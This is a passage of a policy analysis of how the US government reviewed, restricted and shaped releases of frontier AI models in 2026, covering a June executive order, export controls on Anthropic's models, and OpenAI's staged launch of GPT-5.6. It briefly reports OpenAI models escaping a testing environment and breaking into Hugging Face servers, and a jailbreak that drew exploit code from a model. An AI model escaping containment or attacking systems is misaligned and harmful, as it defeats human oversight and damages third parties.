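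The wording also lets the developer set the timing. The government's access period ends on the date the developer plans to release the model to partners, and the developer picks that date. The order allows "up to" 30 days of access, so ten days would also fit the text. Nothing in section 3 lets officials restart or extend the period if they find a problem. The order also does not say when the period ends if a developer skips the partner stage and releases the model directly to the public.

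Even a month's wait could hurt a developer, but the review can run alongside the developer's own final tests and may then add little or no delay.

### What the order rules out, and what it leaves alone

Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is the White House's best evidence that no licensing system exists. An official who cited section 3 to refuse a developer permission to launch would be claiming a power that the text expressly withholds.

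But the clause applies only to section 3. It does not prohibit licensing under other laws or give developers a right to release their models. Section 5(a) also preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The White House put similar language in many earlier orders, so its presence here doesn't suggest a hidden plan. In practice, though, it left the Commerce Department's power over exports in place, so the department could issue the June directive ten days later without contradicting the order.

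Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. So if an agency treated the framework as compulsory, a developer would need legal grounds beyond section 3(c) to sue.

The official who said in July that no permission was required could therefore have been describing section 3 accurately, but section 3 is the only part where officials said they had no power to stop a release.

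### Earlier drafts

Officials considered stronger terms. In May, sources told Axios about a draft that also called for a voluntary framework, but with a longer review and a different end point.

| | May draft, according to Axios's sources | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of government access | At least 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Counted back from | Public release | Release to other trusted partners |
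| Early access for others | Certain critical infrastructure providers | Partners that the developer and the government select together |

The June order made the review lighter by replacing the May draft's 90-day minimum with a 30-day maximum, but the two periods cover different stages of a release. The 90 days would have included any time a model spent with infrastructure providers before its public launch. The 30 days come before the partner stage begins, so a model that spends three months with partners could reach the public four months after officials first see it. News reports often describe the change as a cut from 90 days to 30. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says the window was "trimmed" from the draft that Trump walked away from, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier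 AI Models* says the window's length was among his reasons for walking away.

It is also unclear which draft Trump rejected. Lennett described the signed order as nearly identical to the one the White House shelved, which is hard to reconcile with such a large change to the review. Officials may have shortened the review window before the postponement, or Lennett may have been comparing the rest of the text. Axios based its account on a readout that a second source confirmed. The draft may also have kept changing.

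Tom's Hardware also mentions reports that an early, unsigned version would have made the review mandatory. If those reports are accurate, the administration considered a binding rule and decided against it. That supports the claim that the framework contains no formal veto, though it also means some officials wanted one.

### The August framework

The framework is harder to assess, because almost everything known about its contents comes from unnamed people. The unnamed White House official who confirmed its completion to Axios on 3 August said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had commented on a draft. The official would not disclose the framework's contents, accepting that they were not classified but saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

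Officials went through the text with companies at the White House the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the meeting, and reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. According to sources who spoke to Axios, companies had been able to mark up a draft, but officials at the meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final version. The companies have been working largely from memory since.

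Besides being closed, a covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, people briefed on the meetings told Axios. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan the same. This is some corroboration, but both outlets may have relied on the same few people.

If the reports are accurate, the definition is looser than the June order's. The order ties coverage to advanced cyber abilities, measured against a threshold, while a national security risk could also come from a model's knowledge of biology or from something nobody has thought to test for. The secret threshold may still determine which models count, but one source described the definition to Axios as the government telling developers, in effect, "you know what I mean". OpenAI or Anthropic can probably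 guess that its next flagship is covered. A smaller company with a strong but not leading model would find it harder to tell, although sources expect many such companies to fall outside the framework.

The reported procedure adds some demands that are not in the order. During the 30-day review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access to it. Axios does not specify whose employees, but Nolan takes the report to mean the developer's own staff. This would hinder AI companies, which use unreleased models for their own work, but it could also reduce the risk from those models. Concern arose partly from an incident in July in which OpenAI models escaped an internal testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule about public release would not have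 applied to those models because they were still inside the company.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios's sources. Testing at that stage gives better information about what customers will use, but it also means that any objection comes late, when the developer is ready to launch and a delay would be most expensive. Testing throughout development, which AISI prefers, would give the developer more time to respond, so a last-minute objection would have less force.

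Officials from several parts of the administration, not a single office, would conduct the review. Axios's sources said that after the early-August meeting, companies still did not know who would have access to their models or how to start the process. A developer in this position may find it hard to tell whether an official's concern is the government's view or only that official's. It may then be safest to satisfy every reviewer, which would give each one more influence than the text grants.

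A White House official told Axios that work with industry on implementing the framework was continuing, so some of these gaps may since have closed. Outsiders cannot check while the text stays secret. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing for the text, argues in its *Complaint* (2026) that the government has never specified the framework's basis in statute. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the White House science office handed over 132 pages of records with nearly all of their substance blacked out. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

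There may be defensible reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it were published, an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the order classifies the benchmark separately, and those reasons do not explain why the public is not allowed to know which office runs the review or what happens when it ends. Protect Democracy makes this distinction in its complaint and asks only for the unclassified procedures and terms.

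The later accord between the White House and six AI companies does not fill the gap. The companies signed the one-page text on 29 September, and Trump called its approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadlines CNA reported in December add no terms for government review before release.

### No refusal, and no clearance either

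These texts let the government see a model and give advice. The June order also gives it a schedule and a say in who receives a covered model first. The texts do not let it delay a release, because a developer can set its own release date and keep to it whatever the reviewers find. Nobody who has described the August framework to reporters has mentioned a power to refuse a release, and under section 3(c) the order does not authorise one.

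The government's inability to formally refuse a release has a less obvious disadvantage for developers. A regulator that can refuse approval usually has to give its reasons and approve anyone who meets its standard. The reviewers of AI models have neither obligation. The NSA's review of cryptography papers had an appeals committee even though it was voluntary, but the June order provides no appeal. Legally, there is no decision to appeal, but a developer may still want an appeal if an official's private doubts put its launch at risk.

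A developer also cannot show that it has met the standard, because the standard is secret. This matters most if review becomes expected in practice, because a company could then suffer for failing to meet terms it has never been allowed to read. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

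Of the things the voluntary arrangements lack, a clearance for reviewed models bears most directly on whether they amount to a veto. Diana Kelley, the security chief at the AI security company Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary programmes need accountability to work. Her example was the system researchers use to report software flaws, which matured once it had clear channels, timelines and safe-harbour terms. The June order adds no safe harbour, since section 5(a) leaves the Commerce Department free to act against a model that has gone through the full 30 days without objection. A developer that takes part has the same legal position as one that does not, but officials know much more about what its model can do.

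## Can export controls stop a model's release?

Export controls cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, although they formally covered only foreigners. The June directive was binding and came after the release, so it was a use of export law rather than voluntary pre-release review. The Commerce Department had this kind of power years before Trump signed his June order.

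### From a statute to a letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, as the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad.

BIS keeps a list of the items it controls. Under Biden, it planned to add the weights of advanced models, but under Trump it rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review analysis of the directive. The list therefore had no obvious place for Fable 5.

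BIS can also bypass the list by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once and without public comment. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the agency had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent one to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could send either model to any other country or give it to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the text. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transfer that the letter covered:

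- Sending a model out of the United States
- Sending it from one foreign country to another
- Passing it on within a foreign country
- Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

The last of these is a deemed export. If a company gives controlled technology to a French engineer in San Francisco, this legally counts as an export to France. Universities and biochemical firms often apply for deemed export licences, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status, such as refugees.

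Lutnick set no end date and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The first was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Harvard Law Review finds the choice odd, because the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. BIS could reply that items are often diverted through third countries, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to get around.

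BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* also makes a licence hard to get, because officials review applications "with a presumption of denial". Lutnick had told Anthropic how to apply, but BIS would normally refuse the licence.

The second provision was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and its text, reproduced by LegalFix, gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. But the provision applies to technologies "identified" under an earlier subsection, which calls for a process involving several agencies and a public comment period. Nobody has pointed to such a process for Fable or Mythos.

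Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this gap (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, partly answered the question at a hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because "is informed" letters, unlike licences, do not require sign-off from other departments. This does not explain how the two models came to count as identified technologies under section 4817, though he may be right about such letters in general.

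If the letter was valid, it gave the government a formal veto over foreign access to both models, because Anthropic could not legally provide that access without the government's consent.

### Three days on the market

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times that Fable was coming before its launch on Tuesday 9 June, and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. The first is easier to believe because no US agency had a procedure for approving a model.

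On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. By early Friday the administration was trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and the talks went on for hours.

| Friday 12 June, Eastern time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 1pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" | A source at Anthropic, to Axios |
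| About 2:30pm | The 90 minutes run out with both models still online | Follows from the times above and below |
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic |
| About 10pm | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |

Some accounts treat the ultimatum and the directive as one event. HSF Kramer, for instance, writes that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive. In Axios's chronology, the ultimatum came hours before the directive with no legal order behind it, and Anthropic let the deadline pass.

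Those hours are important evidence on whether the government has a de facto veto. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model and set a deadline, but the company did not comply until they used a binding power. Anthropic may have hoped to change their minds, and it did not yet know the consequences of refusing, but at least that afternoon, a government request alone was not enough to get the model withdrawn.

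The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused to do. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the president, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had declined. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything. Neither side disputes that officials asked for a withdrawal or that the models stayed available until the directive.

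### Why everyone lost access

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained when it restored the models. Checking users' locations would not have helped, because the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States. So the company switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

Checking each customer's passport would have solved only part of the problem. Many businesses build Anthropic's models into their own software, so a request from an American company's account may come from an employee in India or from an automated tool that a foreign contractor set up. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to trace all these connections. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein notes that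 such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

A similar directive might disrupt service less for Americans in the future. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort users by citizenship, it could obey such a directive and keep serving Americans.

### Testing before launch gave no protection

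Extensive joint testing did not protect Anthropic. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Fable as "reviewed and cleared" by the government. The government did review Fable, but the testers had no authority to clear it. Officials later acted on a new finding from Amazon, and even regulators with formal approval powers can usually recall a product when new evidence turns up. But no rule set how strong that evidence had to be, and Anthropic had no right to answer it before losing the product.

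This was also not a fair trial of the review that the June order called for. The directive came before the order's classified tests could have been ready, as Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes. However, Fox Business's sources say the government had told Anthropic to treat Fable as the order's first test case. If so, the first developer to go through the process learned that cooperating before a launch counted for little once officials became alarmed.

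### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Sacks described this as a way to operate a "cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities, but did not provide technical details.

In its rebuttal, Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On these results, a Chinese model could already do everything in Amazon's report, so keeping Fable from Chinese military intelligence did not deny it any of those capabilities.

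The company ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result. Some outside opinion supports it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's reported agreement is awkward for Kessler, who told Congress that the directive rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI carries out such evaluations. Still, officials may consider the remaining risk too high even with strong safeguards. Anthropic's tests also cover only what Amazon demonstrated,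 and a more determined attacker might have got more from the same trick.

Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with Amazon's report. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report of a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their talks. These concerns required different remedies. A better classifier can block a jailbreak but can't secure a vulnerable government network, so Anthropic could not know from the stated concerns what would end the ban.

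### The suspicion of a political motive

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the "supply chain risk" label when the government imposed the export controls. The dispute began when the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because it feared mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

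The government also treated Anthropic differently from its rivals. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos, yet Axios had reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the directive "baffling" because the administration was cutting off close allies from a model while loosening controls on advanced chips for China. Ball said he could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

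Several facts count against revenge as the motive. Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, raised the alarm. Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes, which proves little, but the government lifted the controls in under three weeks, when a vindictive official could have left the licence applications pending. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that same month, so Anthropic was not its only concern, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

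Anthropic's attitude may partly explain the difference. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the takedown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". If these accounts are honest, officials were responding to that attitude as well as to the flaw. They seem to have been genuinely alarmed, but the public evidence does not explain why a worldwide ban was needed.

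### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. Tom Brown, one of its founders, dealt with Lutnick in person while Amodei kept a low profile, which helped reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

In another letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had used Mythos through Anthropic's programme earlier in the month. Lutnick kept the right to change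 the list at any time, and Fable stayed offline.

Legally, the annex only listed where the licence requirement no longer applied. An American firm whose users were all citizens or permanent residents had never needed to be on it. But Anthropic restored Mythos only to the approved organisations on the annex, so in practice the government controlled who got the model, with a legal sanction behind that control.

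The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, and customers regained access to Fable starting 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The four House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about the model's "continued unavailability", so the accounts that date its return to that day cannot be right.

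Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary coding work, so customers got back a slightly less useful model. The company had made promises too. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, recorded three, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

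- To detect and address security risks proactively
- To cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- To report malicious activity to the government

The earlier letter of 26 June had mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases", but only for the two existing models. The extension to future models is the most important part of the settlement. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. A dispute over the company's next model could therefore lead the department to restrict the models Anthropic already sells.

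Anthropic gave more detail in its own post. When a model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards for testing before a broad release. It will also assign staff to work with the testers and set aside significant computing power for them. Anthropic did not promise to wait for approval, and nothing reported from Lutnick's letters requires it to. But unlike other developers, it would now break a promise to the Commerce Department if it left voluntary review.

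Lutnick announced on X that the controls had ended, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later the White House official denied that OpenAI needed any permission for GPT-5.6. The two statements are compatible, since only Anthropic was under an order, but the word "approve" shows that Lutnick, the secretary in charge of export controls, saw his department's job as approving the model.

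### Is using a model an export?

Using export controls to stop a release depends on a doubtful legal step, because the model stays in the United States when a server in Virginia answers a question from someone in Toronto. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might claim to control.

The first is the weights, which are technology in the ordinary sense. Sending them abroad would clearly be an export. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

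Export controls might also cover the model's output. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. According to Harvard Law Review, this probably can't justify the directive, because the letter named the two models but no particular outputs or controlled items. Most of Fable's output is also unrelated to cyberattacks.

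The third is access to the running model, which the directive in effect cut off. For people inside the United States, an export under the regulations requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. For people abroad, the definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* requires an actual shipment or transmission out of the country, "in any manner". When someone abroad uses the model, its answers leave the country but the model itself stays.

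The Commerce Department's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough questions can copy a model's abilities, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct human-readable source code from object code, the form that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The possibility of laborious copying alone has therefore not been enough to make something a release.

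In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. Its members presumably also thought BIS lacked that power, but one chamber's opinion does not settle what an earlier statute means.

Rozenshtein calls the government's authority "plausible", while the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein's view seems closer to right for a ban on sharing the weights, and the Review's for a ban on all foreign use. Whether a court could review such a letter is a separate question. Anthropic obeyed within hours and did not sue, so the directive worked without the government having to prove that it was lawful.

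### A release before launch, at home or in the open

The June directive came after a release, but section 744.22 does not require BIS to wait for one. BIS could write to a developer the day before a launch and forbid foreign access from the start. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order, so the voluntary review carries the threat of binding controls.

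A domestic release is harder to stop. Export law does not restrict what an American company gives to American citizens and permanent residents in the United States. A developer that verified every user, kept the weights on American servers and barred its foreign staff from accessing the model could launch it at home without a licence. Few developers would want to do this for a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users, because they would lose the foreign market and part of their research staff, and one customer who let a foreign contractor log in could put them in breach. But a model for a few dozen American banks or power companies could be released this way, and the government would need some other law to block it.

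Export controls are even less able to reach published weights. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software generally stops being subject to the regulations once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting it on a public website counts, according to SLAC's export guidance, *Publicly Available*. Section 744.22 covers only items that are subject to the regulations, so an "is informed" letter could not apply to weights that anyone can download. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have claimed this exception for Fable as widely distributed software. That argument seems weak, because Fable's customers could use the software but could not obtain a copy to pass on.

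The law is less clear just before publication. Weights that a developer has not yet posted are still subject to the regulations, so BIS could write to the developer before release and demand a licence for any export. The developer could reply that the exception protects the act of posting the weights for everyone. Fouchier made a similar argument to the Dutch government about basic research, but he applied for his licence before any court had decided whether he needed one.

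## Can the government choose a model's first customers?

Until the spring of 2026, developers decided for themselves who got powerful models early. Anthropic picked the partners for Project Glasswing, which gave companies that defend important software access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI ran a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. OpenAI was also giving businesses and governments special early access, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent.

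Developers had a good security reason to start with a short list of customers. If a bank or a browser maker gets a model a few weeks early, it can repair flaws before attackers find them with a similar model. But early access is also a commercial advantage, since the chosen companies can use the best model available while their competitors wait. A government that controls the list therefore decides which companies get the protection and the advantage. Whether it also controls the release depends largely on how much the developer needs the customers who are not on the list.

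### The refused expansion of Mythos

In April 2026 about 50 organisations were using Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company wanted to add about 70 more. The White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 29 April, and an unnamed administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

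One of the two reasons officials gave was the risk of misuse, which was plausible. On the day Anthropic announced its limited release, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos without authorisation. Every new organisation on the list would add accounts that someone could steal or abuse.

The other reason was computing power. The NSA was already using Mythos, and officials feared Anthropic could not serve 120 organisations without making the model worse for the government. David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. The company denied that computing power was a constraint and said talks about adding organisations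 were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The government, a large customer, wanted its supplier to turn other customers away so that its own service would not suffer. A private company would normally have to pay for reserved capacity to get that. This worry about computing power was unrelated to whether Mythos was safe.

Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a blog post from the following days, thezvi doubts that the White House had any legal authority over the matter but thinks Anthropic would have been unwise to refuse. He also cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who thought the White House's refusal did little harm but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favour the well-connected and can be worse than formal regulation. According to the same post, the European Union was pressing Anthropic to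 give access to key European firms, and Anthropic wanted to agree. If that is right, the White House was informally keeping Mythos from foreigners six weeks before the Commerce Department did so by law.

The refusal did not last. Anthropic later said it would give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports, and about 200 firms had used the model through the programme by the time of the June directive. Officials may have relented, or Anthropic may have stopped waiting for them. Either way, officials left existing customers alone and delayed the expansion by a few weeks, which falls short of a veto.

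### How officials came to approve OpenAI's customers

GPT-5.6 is a better test, because OpenAI wanted to sell it to everyone. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the list to around 20.

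The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

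On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had forced Anthropic's models offline 12 days earlier. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Techopedia says Lutnick reportedly warned Altman against a public release without prior approval, but it does not identify a source. Such a warning would come close to a threat in Wu's sense, and Lutnick had just shown that he was willing to act, but Axios's milder account is better supported.

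The next day Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo, first reported by The Information, that the government was approving access "customer by customer". He added that OpenAI had told the government it would prefer a different arrangement in the long term, and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a "couple of weeks later". The memo is fairly good evidence because Altman was writing to employees, not officials, although the head of a company that size must expect such memos to leak.

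### The preview of 26 June

The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. They could use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's programming interface and Codex, its coding tool, but not through ChatGPT, so ordinary users had no access. OpenAI said it would share names with the government, which would give feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company expected to add more customers the following week.

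Officials could probably use this feedback to keep a company off the list, judging by Altman's memo and OpenAI's reported statements. Roytburg and Nolan report the company as saying that the government had to clear customers first, and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, also cites OpenAI as the source for the approval requirement. In its launch post, however, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it simply kept officials informed.

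*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the 20 users as selected by the government. That probably overstates the officials' role, since OpenAI appears to have drawn up the list. OpenAI did not disclose the users' names or what kinds of organisations they were, so outsiders cannot check whether officials rejected anyone or why.

The restriction may also have cut off people who already had the model. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote on X that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Browne did not say why he lost access. If the government's request was the reason, the approved list was narrower than the group OpenAI had chosen for testing.

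OpenAI objected publicly while complying. On the day of the preview, it wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default", arguing that the process kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests that OpenAI did not feel free to launch widely without first accepting a limited preview.

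However, OpenAI had its own safety reasons for going slowly. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level in its internal risk framework, but gave all three versions the lower rating of "High", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company said it was phasing the release partly because such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model.

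OpenAI also had tests left to run. Roytburg and Nolan report that it had already spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and that people were to keep attacking the model for two more weeks before the wider launch. The preview lasted almost exactly that long. If OpenAI would have finished those two weeks of testing before a public launch anyway, the government's request barely delayed the launch. But OpenAI may have planned the extra testing only because the preview gave it more time.

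### Three accounts of how it ended

During the preview, CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, a source told Axios. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 After US Scrutiny, CEO Says "Made Many Changes"*, Altman later told CNBC that officials had flagged concerns and that OpenAI "made many changes through the process". He called the exchange collaborative and the government's technical abilities "impressive".

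Altman did not say what the changes were. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had altered the models themselves, and the company did not answer its questions in time. If the changes responded to the officials' concerns, the government influenced the product as well as its list of buyers. That isn't necessarily bad, since OpenAI may have been glad to fix problems its own testers had missed.

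On 7 July the restrictions came to an end, and the people involved described this differently.

| Who | What they said |
|---|---|
| A source, to Axios | After more testing and meetings, the administration gave OpenAI the green light for a broad launch |
| A White House official, to Axios | The government neither requires nor grants permission, and companies decide the timing and scope of releases |
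| OpenAI, on X | GPT-5.6 "will launch publicly this Thursday", and preview access is expanding globally at once |

*OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (Geo News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's post, which does not mention permission and so supports neither of the other accounts. In June, however, OpenAI told Axios that the government knew of its plans for a wider launch and supported them unless the additional testing raised concerns. If so, OpenAI was waiting to hear whether officials had concerns, whether or not anyone called their answer permission.

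The timing suggests but does not prove that OpenAI was waiting for officials. Axios published its source's account before OpenAI confirmed the launch date late that night, and a company waiting for officials would announce its date soon after hearing from them. But the source could also have been leaking a date that OpenAI had chosen on its own.

The White House official's statement is least convincing about the scope of the release. Altman had told his staff that the government was approving customers one at a time, so the choice of customers did not rest "entirely" with OpenAI. The denial may well be right as a statement of law, since nobody has identified a rule that required OpenAI to seek approval. The White House also had a political reason to avoid the word "approval". The news agency AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, described it as wary of seeming to favour regulation.

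### What thirteen days can prove

GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened. Without the request, OpenAI would probably have launched it widely on or near 26 June. The company disliked the arrangement and had not foreseen its strictest terms. But it had allowed for some staggering of the release, and it has not published a launch date that it set before the talks, so 13 days is a reasonable but inexact estimate of the delay.

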